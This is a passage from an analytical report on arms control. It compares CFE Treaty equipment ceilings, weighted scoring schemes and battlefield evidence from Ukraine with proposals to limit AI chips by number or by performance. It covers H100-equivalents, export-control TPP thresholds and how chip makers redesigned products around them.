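This approach avoids deciding how many tanks a missile is worth. Notice that missiles were moving into range would give the other side time to react, and an unannounced move would itself be a warning if satellites detected it. But an aircraft or ship can come within range much faster than an armoured division can assemble. Richter would also need a workable definition of striking distance for weapons with very different ranges.

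Zellner (2018), in *Optionen konventioneller Rüstungskontrolle jenseits des KSE-Vertrags*, would replace equality between two alliances with sufficiency, which means that each state keeps only the forces it needs for its own or its allies' security and does not try to dominate another state. No simple formula defines sufficiency, so the states concerned would have to negotiate until each found the others' forces acceptable. The result would probably be several political agreements instead of one binding treaty.

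Zellner also suggests that the first omissions to tackle should be capabilities that European states can deal with among themselves, that already exist or are close to entering service, and that can be verified. These criteria rule out cyberattacks, which can come from anywhere in the world, but leave air and sea transport, air defence, long-range missiles and drones as candidates. He does not work out a limit for any of them and calls for others to develop a few concrete examples.

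### The German Council's points system

DGAP proposes a single weighted count that covers every category. Each type of equipment would get a score based on its components, such as its engine, radar and weapons. A state could hold any mixture of equipment whose total score stays under its ceiling. Tankers, communication satellites and command equipment would receive high scores, so a state would have to give up other forces to have more of them.

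The paper illustrates this with two air forces of almost equal value.

| Air force | Aircraft | Number | Points each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modern | Eurofighter | 10 | 160 | 1,600 |
| Modern | Tornado ECR, for attacking air defences | 4 | 160 | 640 |
| Modern | Tornado IDS, for attacking ground targets | 10 | 140 | 1,400 |
| Modern | A330 tanker | 2 | 250 | 500 |
| **Modern, all aircraft** | | **26** | | **4,140** |
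| Older | F-4 Phantom | 35 | 75 | 2,625 |
| Older | Alpha Jet | 30 | 50 | 1,500 |
| **Older, all aircraft** | | **65** | | **4,125** |

DGAP gives the modern total as 4,160, but the figures add up to 4,140. Under the CFE Treaty, the modern force would count as 24 combat aircraft, because the tankers would not count, and the older force as 65. In a similar example for two armies, 165 modern items score about the same as 400 older ones.

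The scores only illustrate the method, since DGAP based them loosely on a computer strategy game. A real agreement would face the same disputes over scores and secrecy that made a weighted count unattractive in 1990. DGAP suggests that military experts could draft the scores and a political body could approve them twice a year. It concedes that a decision on a new weapon could easily fail if relations worsened.

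A fixed score also suits force multipliers poorly. Two tankers are worth 500 points in the table whether they support 24 fighters or none, but without fighters they add nothing to an attack. In the formula for air power, m matters only when multiplied by n. A points system would have to score whole forces rather than single items to count these effects correctly.

A state free to choose its own mixture could give up tanks and use the points for long-range missiles or special forces, which might make a surprise attack easier. DGAP recognises this risk. Separate ceilings for the most threatening weapons would reduce it, but they would also remove some of the flexibility that makes the proposal attractive.

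### Why armour and artillery could still be worth limiting

Richter defends the five old categories, arguing that they are still very important for offensives. Missiles and aircraft can destroy an army's vehicles, but an invader also has to move troops forward, protect them and hold land. If limits leave the invader too few armoured vehicles and artillery pieces to do this, superior reconnaissance will not fully make up for the shortage.

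The argument is strongest when both sides have similar support. If m is 1 for one army and 0 for the other, the first needs only half as many tanks of the same quality to reach the same value in the formula. A cap on n still limits each army's total value, unless the army can keep raising m. This is a reason to keep the old ceilings, but it does not justify treating armies with equal numbers of tanks as equally strong.

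Zagorski (2024) writes in *The Future of European Arms Control and the OSCE after the War* that the proposals of 2018 to 2022 still centered on the CFE categories. Zagorski, who works at a research institute of the Russian Academy of Sciences, thinks the war in Ukraine requires reconsidering that choice. He believes a new agreement should focus on how quickly a state can deploy forces across a border and how long it can keep them fighting. He cautions that arms control can reduce the risk of an unintended war but cannot prevent a deliberate one.

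### Drones and old tanks in Ukraine

Drones now cause most of the casualties in Ukraine. A Latvian intelligence report of January 2026, cited in AzVision's *Drones caused 3 out of every 4 Ukraine war casualties* (2026), estimated that they caused 70 to 80 percent of deaths and injuries on both sides. In April, Fortune (2026) also attributed the "vast majority" of casualties to drones.

Ukraine's own figures are higher. It counted 35,351 Russian casualties in March 2026 and attributed 96 percent of them to drones, according to Al Jazeera's *Russia suffers ‘record’ soldier casualties as Ukraine ups drone production* (2026). The defence minister said Ukraine had video of every strike in the count. This method probably favours drones over artillery, because drones carry cameras. The Latvian range is therefore a better guide to the war as a whole, though it is also an estimate by a government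 that supports Ukraine.

Russia's advances in 2025 at first seem to weaken the case for the old categories. Euromaidan Press, a Ukrainian news site, reports that Russia switched from massive assaults to infiltration by small groups and took 31 to 34 percent more territory than in 2024. Soldiers can evidently take ground without a large armoured force.

But they took it slowly and with heavy losses. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s advance in Ukraine slows as casualties per square kilometer rise 3.5-fold* (2026) puts the peak rate in 2025 at 450 to 550 square kilometres a month. A full year at that rate would have given Russia about 1 percent of Ukraine. The advance slowed in 2026, and Ukrainian drone operators said that infiltration units on foot were losing 14 of every 15 soldiers. This is far from the sudden, large-scale offensive that the CFE Treaty was meant to prevent. Russian armoured columns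 had taken much more land in the first weeks of the 2022 invasion.

The war thus supports a narrower version of the defence. An army can advance on foot, but a rapid conquest still seems to need armoured vehicles that can survive the journey. Drones make their survival harder and, according to the Latvian report, reduce either side's chance of a strategic breakthrough. A comparison of tanks and guns that leaves out drones is misleading, but in Ukraine drones have partly served the treaty's purpose by helping defenders stop offensives.

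Adding drones to the ceilings would be difficult. Richter says the treaty's definitions could technically cover unmanned combat aircraft, and the definition of combat aircraft does not mention a pilot. These definitions would work for a large drone that carries missiles and returns to base, but a small drone that explodes on its target is closer to a munition, and armies use such drones in enormous numbers.

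UNITED24 Media's *Ukrainian Drones Hit Over 800,000 Russian Military Targets* (2026) reports an official Ukrainian claim of more than 800,000 hits between the start of the year and 22 June, or about 4,600 a day. If every hit used up one drone, Ukraine would have used 6,800 drones in a day and a half, which is as many combat aircraft as the treaty allowed a whole alliance. The actual rate is uncertain because some drones survive to strike again and many miss, but a count of drones in storage would be a poor guide to how many a state could send into battle over a month. A limit on production, which Krause proposed for other weapons, would suit drones better, although small workshops would be much harder to inspect than tank factories.

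Russia and Ukraine have also both fought with old tanks. Russia sent T-62s to the front in 2022 and T-54s and T-55s from 2023, while Ukraine received Leopard 1s and modernised T-55s from its allies. Crews have often used the oldest Russian tanks as artillery, firing from a distance, where their thin armour and poor sights matter less. Drones may narrow the gap between old and new tanks, because they can attack the roof, where even a modern tank has relatively thin armour.

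Russia's return of its oldest tanks to service gives some support to counting a T-55, since a state with heavy losses may still find a use for one. It does not show that a T-55 is worth as much as a modern tank. Russia was losing newer tanks in large numbers at the time, so the return is better evidence of a shortage than of the old tanks' quality.

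## A fixed number of AI chips while the chips improve

Tanks from the 1950s are still of some use in Ukraine, but AI chips, the processors that companies use to train and run AI models, become outdated much faster. If a limit counted every AI chip equally, owners could stay within it and still multiply their computing power within a few years by replacing old chips with newer ones.

### Why a limit on AI might count chips

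States could count the chips that train AI models much as the CFE parties counted tanks, because chips are physical objects, whereas anyone with a copy of a model can make another. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted a treaty to hold back AI that would be far more capable than people in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. They argue that states could verify it because AI chips are expensive and specialised, and developers of the most advanced models need thousands of them.

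According to *What you need to know about AI chips*, by the research institute Epoch AI, an Nvidia H100 cost $34,000 when it came out in 2022, and the leading projects need tens to hundreds of thousands of chips. TSMC makes nearly all advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan, and depends on machines that only the Dutch company ASML can build. Three firms supply most of the fast memory the chips use. By late 2025 the five largest chip designers had shipped about 20 million AI chips, 500 times the number of tanks the CFE Treaty allowed in Europe.

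In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) think this concentration would let inspectors follow every new chip from the factory to the building where it is installed. If tracking failed, states could halt production, because only a handful of factories make the chips. The paper covers only technical feasibility, and legal or political objections might stop such a scheme long before technical limits did.

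### The capacity that a fixed number allows

A hardware generation is a family of AI chips that share one design. If an owner holds n₉ chips of generation g, each with performance p₉, and the cap is N chips, then:

Capacity = Σ₉ n₉ × p₉, where Σ₉ n₉ ≤ N

Once the owner has replaced every chip with the newest model, its total capacity is N × p(newest), where N is the number of chips and p(newest) is the capacity of each new chip. The cap limits only N, so total capacity can still grow as chips improve.

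If performance doubles every d years, capacity after t years of full replacement is 2^(t/d) times its starting level. To keep capacity constant, the parties would have to divide the cap by the same factor. The table uses a cap of 100,000 chips and assumes performance doubles every two years.

| Years after the start | Performance of the newest chip | Capacity under a fixed cap | Cap that would hold capacity level |
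|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 100,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 50,000 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 | 25,000 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | 12,500 |

Few owners would replace everything at once. If an owner replaces the oldest quarter of its chips each year, then after the first few years its fleet is always a mix of the last four years' models, with about 64 percent of the capacity of an all-new fleet. That capacity still doubles every two years, so gradual replacement delays the growth but doesn't lower its rate.

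### Recent Nvidia generations

Chip makers state performance in arithmetic operations per second, and the figure depends on how many bits the chip uses for each number. Fewer bits make the arithmetic faster but less precise. The table gives each chip's performance with 16-bit numbers and does not count operations that the chip can skip because some of the numbers are zero. The figure for Rubin comes from Nvidia and the others from Epoch AI.

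| Chip | Release | Operations per second | Capacity of 100,000 chips | Chips needed to match 100,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| V100 | June 2017 | 1.2 × 10¹⁴ | 1.2 × 10¹⁹ | 825,000 |
| A100 | May 2020 | 3.1 × 10¹⁴ | 3.1 × 10¹⁹ | 319,000 |
| H100 | September 2022 | 9.9 × 10¹⁴ | 9.9 × 10¹⁹ | 100,000 |
| B200 | March 2024 | 2.2 × 10¹⁵ | 2.2 × 10²⁰ | 45,000 |
| B300 | August 2025 | 2.5 × 10¹⁵ | 2.5 × 10²⁰ | 39,600 |
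| Rubin | 2026 | 4.0 × 10¹⁵ | 4.0 × 10²⁰ | 24,750 |

Rubin began shipping about four years after the H100 came out and performs about four times as many operations, so the real chips closely match the invented example. Nvidia is helping to build a national AI facility in Japan with 27,500 Rubins. In 16-bit arithmetic, the facility would have slightly more capacity than 100,000 H100s but use just over a quarter of a 100,000-chip cap.

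Rubin's improvement looks smaller in 16-bit operations than it would in other formats. Rubin performs 1.8 times as many 16-bit operations as the B200. Tom's Hardware's *Examining Nvidia's 60 exaflop Vera Rubin POD* puts the improvement over the previous generation in Nvidia's 4-bit format at 3.5 times for training and five times for running models, though the fivefold figure includes skipped operations.

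Nvidia also claims that its Rubin systems can train one type of large model with a quarter as many processors as the previous generation. If so, a cap of 100,000 chips would allow as much of this training as 400,000 of the older chips. The figure is Nvidia's own projection for a training job it chose, but faster memory and better links between chips could plausibly add to the gain from faster arithmetic.

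### How fast the cap would loosen

Epoch AI has published two growth rates for chip performance. It estimates growth of 36 percent a year in 16-bit performance, and its overview, updated in November 2026, gives about 60 percent a year since 2015 for machine-learning performance per chip. The higher rate probably includes gains from shorter number formats and from circuits designed for AI arithmetic, which Epoch describes as additional to the 16-bit trend.

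| Growth in performance per chip | Doubling time | Capacity after 4 years | Cap to hold it level after 4 years | Capacity after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 36% a year | 2.3 years | 3.4 times | 29,000 | 22 times |
| 41% a year (the example) | 2 years | 4 times | 25,000 | 32 times |
| 60% a year | 1.5 years | 6.6 times | 15,000 | 110 times |

The ten-year figures assume that past trends continue. That is doubtful for the higher rate, because common AI number formats have already shrunk from 32 bits to 8 or 4, and Epoch AI sees little or no room to shrink them further.

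Even a cap that loosened this fast would slow growth, because companies have also been buying many more chips. The total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, according to Epoch AI. If performance per chip grew 1.6-fold a year, the number of chips sold grew by roughly the same factor. At those rates, capacity would grow 39-fold in four years without a cap and 6.6-fold with one.

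Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that Broadcom, which supplies Google's own AI chip, the TPU, shipped about 800,000 of them in the third quarter of 2026, around 65 percent more than in the quarter before. Their combined computing power doubled because more of them were powerful models, so a count of chips alone would have understated the growth in computing power.

### What counts as one chip

An inspector knew that a turret and a hull made one tank, but AI processors are harder to separate into units. A manufacturer can put several pieces of silicon, called dies, into a single package along with memory. The H100 has one processor die, while the B200 and Rubin have two each.

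In March 2025 Nvidia switched from counting each package as a GPU to counting each die. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the company's GTC conference that calling a two-die Blackwell chip one GPU "was wrong" (Rev, *GTC Keynote with NVIDIA CEO Jensen Huang*). The coming rack of 72 Rubin packages would therefore be called NVL144, although SemiAnalysis pointed out that its architecture was similar to that of the existing NVL72 rack, which also had 72 packages.

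CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports that Nvidia later went back to counting packages and renamed the rack NVL72. According to HotHardware's *NVIDIA Unveils Vera Rubin Platform And Groq 3 Integration* (2026), Nvidia did this to keep the names consistent with earlier ones. The rack's GPU count had gone from 72 to 144 and back, although the number of packages had not changed.

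The next model, Rubin Ultra, has four dies in each package. According to heise online's *Kyber Rack* (2026), Nvidia first called a system with 144 of these packages NVL576, after the number of dies. The Decoder now calls such a system NVL144. Under a treaty that relied on product names, an "NVL144" would have counted as 144 dies in 2025 and 576 a year later.

A cap could also count other units. Nvidia sells a "superchip" that combines two Rubin GPUs with one general-purpose processor, and Nvidia's specification gives a total for all the Nvidia and memory chips in a rack. The table shows what a cap of 100,000 would allow under each definition if every owner used the Rubin rack.

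| What counts as one | Number in one rack | 16-bit capacity under a cap of 100,000, in operations per second |
|---|---|---|
| Whole rack | 1 | 2.9 × 10²² |
| Superchip | 36 | 8.0 × 10²⁰ |
| GPU package | 72 | 4.0 × 10²⁰ |
| GPU die | 144 | 2.0 × 10²⁰ |
| Any Nvidia or memory chip | 1,296 | 2.2 × 10¹⁹ |

Nobody is likely to propose counting each rack as one chip, although Tom's Hardware describes a rack's 72 GPUs as behaving like a single accelerator. Even without racks, the plausible definitions of a chip, from superchip to die, give counts that differ by a factor of four, as much as the improvement from the H100 to Rubin.

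Counting dies rather than packages would remove some of the growth. Per die, the B200 performs only about 11 percent more 16-bit operations than the H100, so most of its advantage comes from having a second die. Rubin performs about twice as many per die as the H100 and four times as many per package. But a die can be almost any size, which leaves a loophole. Cerebras, an American company, makes a processor from most of a silicon wafer, the disc normally cut into dozens of large dies. The parties could set a maximum area for one die, much as the CFE Treaty set weight and calibre lines, and count anything bigger as several dies.

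### What owners and designers would do

Suppose an owner has 50,000 A100s and 50,000 H100s, and its cap falls from 100,000 to 70,000. It gives up 30,000 of the older chips and later replaces the rest with Rubins.

| Stage | A100s | H100s | Rubins | Item count | Operations per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50,000 | 50,000 | 0 | 100,000 | 6.5 × 10¹⁹ |
| After the cut | 20,000 | 50,000 | 0 | 70,000 | 5.6 × 10¹⁹ |
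| After replacement | 0 | 0 | 70,000 | 70,000 | 2.8 × 10²⁰ |

The cut lowers the count by 30 percent but capacity by only 14 percent. Replacement then raises capacity to 4.3 times its original level. In the earlier example with tanks, the same two steps left the state only 9 percent stronger.

Cost slowed the replacement of tanks, but it would slow the replacement of AI chips less. Newer chips cost more each, but Epoch AI estimates that performance per dollar rose by about 49 percent a year between early 2023 and late 2025, so owners already have a commercial reason to upgrade. Huang said that once Blackwell was shipping in volume, "you couldn't give Hoppers away", referring to the generation that includes the H100. He was promoting Blackwell, and many older chips remain in use, but Epoch's data support a milder version of his claim. For leading chips since the V100, the median time from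 a chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years.

Limited electricity would not prevent owners from replacing their chips either. Huang said that a 100-megawatt data centre could hold 45,000 Hopper dies, and Nvidia says the same amount of power will run 40,000 Rubins. An owner who replaced the Hoppers with Rubins would have fewer chips but about 3.6 times the 16-bit capacity.

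A cap would also change which chips people buy. Suppose a small chip costs $10,000 and a large one, four times as fast, costs $50,000. A buyer without a cap would buy four small chips and save $10,000. A buyer whose cap allowed only one more chip would pay the extra $10,000 for the large one. Demand for small, cheap chips would fall, and designers would have more reason to fit as much performance as possible into each unit counted under the cap.

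Chip designers are already packing more into each unit. Nvidia went from one die in a package to two, and Rubin Ultra will have four. Jon Peddie Research (2026) reports that Feynman, the generation planned for 2028, will stack dies vertically. Nvidia made these choices without any cap on chips, so they show only that this approach is feasible. Heat limits it somewhat, since a Rubin Ultra rack will draw 600 kilowatts, but a binding cap would make expensive cooling easier to justify.

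### Tank generations and chip generations

The M1A1 scored 34 percent higher than the M60A1 on the US Army's index, a gain that took about two decades, or roughly 1.5 percent a year. AI chips have improved by at least 34 percent every year, even at Epoch's lower rate.

The two measures are not strictly comparable, because operations per second measure only how fast a chip does arithmetic, and the Gulf War suggested that the index could understate the newer tank's advantage. But even if one M1A1 had been worth four M60A1s, tanks would have taken about 20 years to make a gain that Nvidia's chips made in four years.

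Nvidia plans a new product line every two years and an upgrade in the years between. The CFE parties, by comparison, had five years from signature to reduce their equipment to the ceilings. Over five years, performance per chip would grow by a factor of 4.7 at Epoch's lower rate and 10.5 at the higher one. If negotiators set a limit on the number of chips based on the models then on sale, it would allow far more computing power than they intended by the time it took full effect.

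### What a plain count offers

Despite these faults, an item count would be easy to declare and check. An owner would report how many chips it had and where they were. Inspectors could match serial numbers against the factory's records, as CFE inspectors did with howitzers and tanks before and after destruction. They would not need to know what the chips were computing, which companies would be reluctant to reveal.

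An item count would count each chip as one, so the parties would not have to agree on a score either. Much of the information needed for a score is public for chips, unlike for tanks, but scoring them would still require the parties to choose a number format. An owner of Rubins would want to count each as 1.8 Blackwells, and a rival might insist on 3.5.

Of the eight proposals for controlling AI that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, seven include a similar record, a registry of where chips are, and six would track production. States would need a registry even if they limited total performance instead of the number of chips, because they could not add up the performance of chips they had not found.

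The list would be far from complete at first. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million chips to the companies that owned them. They expect that states could trace many of the rest, but that about a million might remain unaccounted for. Better chips also make hidden capacity harder to find. A facility with 10,000 H100s draws around 10 megawatts, and satellites can't reliably identify facilities much smaller than that by their cooling equipment. About 2,500 Rubins would have the same 16-bit capacity but draw only about 6 megawatts, based on the 2.5 kilowatts per chip implied by Nvidia's figures.

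The parties could keep counting chips regardless of quality and lower the cap on a fixed schedule. To hold capacity level, they would have to cut the cap by 26 percent a year if performance per chip grew by 36 percent a year, or by 38 percent if performance grew by 60 percent. After four years, an owner that had kept its 100,000 H100s without upgrading would have to give up between 71,000 and 85,000 of them, although its capacity had never grown. The parties would also have to forecast performance growth to set the schedule. If they planned for 36 percent and the actual rate was 60 percent, capacity would still rise by about 18 percent a year.

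An item count would work much better if nobody could replace old chips with new ones. If chip production stopped, p would stay fixed for every chip, and capacity could only fall as chips wore out or broke. Stopping production would be far more drastic than anything in the CFE Treaty, which did not restrict tank factories.

### Whether anyone has proposed a plain count

Four of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten examined set numerical thresholds. These limit the total operations used to train a model, the operations a system can perform per second, or both, rather than the number of chips. The draft by Scher and colleagues would forbid anyone to keep computing power exceeding that of 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. This limit would allow 16 H100s, but only about four Rubins if the parties compared the chips by 16-bit performance. Two of the proposals, including this draft,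 also provide for caps on chip production.

In another of the four, Anthony Aguirre sets a strict limit of 10²⁰ operations per second. That equals about 101,000 H100s or 25,000 Rubins in 16-bit arithmetic, so the number of chips allowed would fall automatically as chips improved. As of December 2026, no state appears to have accepted a cap on AI chips by either method. Scher and colleagues acknowledged in 2025 that the political will for their proposed agreement did not yet exist.

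## Counting AI chips by performance

Under a weighted count, an owner who buys faster AI chips is allowed fewer of them. In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group concerned with risks from advanced AI, published a draft treaty that would score chips by their performance. American export controls have done so since 2022, long enough to show how chip makers respond.

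### The H100-equivalent

The draft measures computing capacity in H100-equivalents. One unit is the capacity of a single Nvidia H100, which performs 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If an owner has nᵢ chips of model i, each performing pᵢ trillion operations per second, then:

H100-equivalents = Σᵢ nᵢ × pᵢ / 989

The owner in the earlier example, with 50,000 A100s and 50,000 H100s, has about 65,800 H100-equivalents. A cap at that level would allow about 16,300 Rubins, while a plain count would allow 100,000. The unit never needs updating, because each new model's score depends on its own speed.

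Scher and colleagues apply a threshold of 16 H100-equivalents, worth about $500,000 in 2025, to each cluster outside a monitored facility. They do not cap the world's total capacity. Chips belong to one cluster if they are in the same place, work on the same task, or are connected between machines at more than 25 gigabits per second, which is faster than an ordinary internet connection. Two servers with eight H100s each are exactly at the threshold, and adding a third would exceed it.

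A cluster also exceeds the threshold if its chips have more than 1,280 GB of memory in total, the amount in 16 H100s. The draft includes this second test to stop people from spreading a forbidden training run over many small clusters. The table applies both tests to six chips, using their makers' published specifications.

| Chip | H100-equivalents each | Memory each | Chips allowed by capacity | Chips allowed by memory |
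|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 | 0.32 | 80 GB | 50 | 16 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1.00 | 80 GB | 16 | 16 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1.00 | 141 GB | 16 | 9 |
| Nvidia H20 | 0.15 | 96 GB | 106 | 13 |
| AMD MI325X | 1.32 | 256 GB | 12 | 5 |
| Nvidia Rubin | 4.04 | 288 GB | 3 | 4 |

The stricter test applies, and for four of the six chips that is the memory test. An owner of H200s would reach the memory limit first, even though the draft's commentary says that memory matters less than operations per second. An A100 and an H100 also count equally under the memory test because both have 80 GB, although the H100 is three times as fast. For these two models, the draft's small-cluster rule works like an item count.

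### Limits on training computation

The draft also limits the total operations a developer can use to train a model. Training runs above 10²⁴ operations would be illegal. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site, and smaller runs would need no permission. The limit for further training of models that existed before the agreement would be 10²³ operations.

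The two kinds of limit fit together through a simple formula. If n chips each perform p operations per second, and the developer achieves a fraction u of that speed in practice, then after t seconds:

Training computation = n × p × u × t

An unmonitored owner of sixteen H100s, using 8-bit numbers at half the chips' maximum speed, could reach the lower limit of 10²² operations in 7.3 days and the upper limit of 10²⁴ in two years. A data centre with 100,000 H100s could reach the upper limit in under three hours.

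The upper limit is below the amount of computation developers were already using to train models in 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, and between 50 and 100 existing models had exceeded 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody can predict at what scale a model becomes dangerous, and because they expected better methods to produce more capable models with the same number of operations.

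They also made the numbers easy to change. If delay would be a security risk, the head of the agreement's technical body could change the training limits or the cluster size immediately, for 30 days. After that, the change would need approval from an executive council whose only initial members are the United States and China, each with a veto. The CFE Treaty's Joint Consultative Group also worked by consensus, but all the parties had to agree before a change took effect.

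The draft cites three precedents for numerical limits: the 1974 treaty that capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons, the 1991 START treaty and the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty. It does not include the CFE Treaty among them. The naval treaty is the closest of the three to a weighted count because it limited warships by displacement, so a heavier ship used up more of a navy's allowance.

### Total processing performance

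American export rules use a score called total processing performance, or TPP. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which writes these rules, defines it as:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the number of multiply-accumulate steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions. Each step consists of one multiplication and one addition, so the performance formula multiplies MacTOPS by 2. MacTOPS excludes the gain from skipping zeros. If a chip gets different scores in different number formats, the highest score counts.

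The H100 performs 494.5 trillion 16-bit steps per second, so its TPP is 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824. The A100 performs 156 trillion, so its TPP is 2 × 156 × 16 = 4,992. An H100 therefore counts as about 3.2 A100s, the same ratio as when chips are counted in H100-equivalents.

Multiplying by bit length lets the rules compare chips that use different formats. On many chips, halving the number of bits doubles the speed, so the product stays the same. An H100 performs almost exactly twice as many 8-bit operations as 16-bit ones, so its TPP is practically the same in both formats.

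Export controls have used such a score before. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006), the United States replaced an older measure of computers, in millions of theoretical operations per second, with adjusted peak performance. The Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of states that coordinate their export controls, had agreed on the change in December 2005. The new measure counted only arithmetic with numbers of at least 64 bits, which suited the scientific supercomputers of the time. It would not count the 16-bit and 8-bit arithmetic that makes an H100 valuable for AI.

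### Chips redesigned to fall below the thresholds

The first controls on AI chips, in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), took effect in stages from 7 October 2022. A chip needed a licence for export to China if it both scored at least 4,800 on a measure equivalent to TPP and had links to other chips that carried at least 600 GB per second.

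The A100 met both tests. Nvidia responded with the A800, which had the same processor but slower links, and later slowed the H100's links in the same way to make the H800. The controls covered only chips that met both tests, so the new models kept their full arithmetic speed.

| Chip | TPP | Links to other chips | Memory bandwidth | Position under the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 600 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s | Controlled from 2022 |
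| A800 | 4,992 | 400 GB/s | 2,000 GB/s | Exempt until 2023 |
| H100 | 15,824 | 900 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | Controlled from 2022 |
| H800 | 15,824 | 400 GB/s | 3,350 GB/s | Exempt until 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 900 GB/s | 4,000 GB/s | Below the 2023 lines; licence needed from April 2025 |

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the chip criteria with simpler ones. The new rule dropped the test of a chip's links, so any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needed a licence. It also set lower thresholds for chips with a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the processor's area in square millimetres. Without these, a buyer could have evaded the main threshold by combining many small, efficient chips.

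Nvidia then designed the H20. One of the lower thresholds combined a TPP of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, and another combined a TPP of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. The H20 has a TPP of 2,368 and a density of about 2.9, so its TPP was just over 1 percent below the first threshold and its density about 9 percent below the second. To make up for its slow arithmetic, Nvidia gave it full-speed links and faster memory than the H100's, neither of which counted towards its score under the rules. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia it would need a licence for the H20 too.

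Tank designers had a similar reason to stay just below the CFE Treaty's weight and calibre thresholds, but a new tank takes many years to develop, while Nvidia released new chips within months of each export rule.

A quota on total score would remove part of this incentive. Under a threshold, cutting a chip's TPP from 2,400 to 2,368 can decide whether a company may sell it, while the same cut would reduce the amount of quota the chip uses by only 1.3 percent. But designers would still gain by improving whatever the score leaves out. For each point of TPP, an H20 has eight times as much memory bandwidth as an H100, so a buyer who mainly needed bandwidth would get more of it from the same quota by choosing H20s.

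### From thresholds to quotas

A threshold on single chips does not limit how many permitted chips a country buys. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security tried to limit quantities as well, with a rule on the "global diffusion" of advanced AI models and large clusters of chips. Close American allies could still buy freely, while China and other countries under arms embargoes remained barred from buying. Most other countries each received an allocation of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027.

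This was a weighted count, so a country could use its 790 million TPP for about 49,900 H100s, 158,000 A100s, or a mixture. Orders of up to 26.9 million TPP a year for each buyer, equal to 1,700 H100s, did not count against the country's total, and companies that met security conditions could apply for separate allowances.

The quotas never came into operation. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying with most of the rule, BIS announced plans to rescind it. Companies that apply to export AI chips must still state the total TPP of each item in the order, according to a copy of the regulations on CustomsMobile.

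The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) set a different kind of volume limit in its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which took effect on 15 January 2026. BIS had presumed that it would deny licences to sell advanced AI chips to China. It now considers applications case by case if the chip has a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 GB per second. The rule names the Nvidia H200 and the AMD MI325X as examples. The MI325X has a TPP of about 20,900, less than half a percent below the limit. According to JD Supra, President Trump had announced the sales in December 2025 in exchange for a 25 percent fee for the US government.

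The exporter must certify that its shipments of a product to China and Macau will not exceed half the amount of that product it has shipped to American customers. A model's performance score determines whether it is eligible, and every chip of an eligible model then counts as one item.

Suppose a company has sold 400,000 H200s in the United States. It could sell up to 200,000 to China, if BIS granted the licences. The H200 uses the same processor as the H100 and has the same TPP, so those 200,000 chips would total about 3.2 billion TPP, four times the allocation that the 2025 rule gave a whole country for three years. Because the limit is a ratio of US sales, it would also rise with every further sale there.

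The 2026 rule makes redesign harder. It covers only chips that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it, so a company can't create a new model to fit the thresholds. Exporters must explain any change in a chip's specifications since its launch. An independent American laboratory must also test a sample from each shipment before export, whereas CFE inspectors never had to test performance.

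The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) could revise its scoring so often because it needed nobody else's consent. It defended the speed of the 2022 rule by arguing that a six-month delay would have given buyers in China time to stockpile equipment. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge, said in a BIS statement on the 2026 rule that controls "should evolve with changes in technology". The parties to a treaty would have to negotiate each revision, and some of them would own the chips whose scores were about to rise.

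### Why a single score is open to dispute

Even one government can use different performance criteria in different policies. The day before the H200 rule took effect, President Trump imposed a 25 percent import duty on certain AI chips. Covington's *US Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy* (2026) notes that the duty uses similar but not identical performance criteria. The 2022 rule received 43 sets of comments on 78 topics. One commenter complained that only a small group of experts could understand it. BIS disagreed but simplified the calculation.

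Number format is one source of dispute. The draft treaty defines an H100-equivalent as either 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second or a TPP of 15,824. The two definitions are equivalent for the H100 but not for newer chips. Nvidia lists Rubin at about 4 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second but 35 quadrillion 4-bit operations per second for training.

| Measure for one Rubin | Calculation | TPP | H100-equivalents | Rubins allowed by the capacity test |
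|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit arithmetic | 4,000 × 16 | 64,000 | 4.0 | 3 |
| 4-bit arithmetic | 35,000 × 4 | 140,000 | 8.8 | 1 |

The choice affects how well the cluster limit supports the limit on training. Under the draft, even a 4-bit operation counts in full towards the training limits. If a developer could train entirely in 4-bit arithmetic at half of maximum speed, three unmonitored Rubins would reach 10²⁴ operations in about seven months, not the two years that the limit of 16 H100s implies. The parties could close this gap by adopting the American practice of using the highest TPP.

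Memory can reverse the ranking of two chips. An H100 and an H20 can each run a language model with 70 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At 8 bits each, the parameters take up 70 GB, which fits in either chip's memory. The chip has to read all 70 GB to produce each token (a word or part of a word). For a single user, reading takes far longer than the arithmetic, so the maximum number of tokens per second is roughly the memory bandwidth divided by the size of the model.

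| Task | Limiting factor | H100 | H20 | Faster chip |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Arithmetic | 989 trillion operations per second | 148 trillion operations per second | H100, by 6.7 times |
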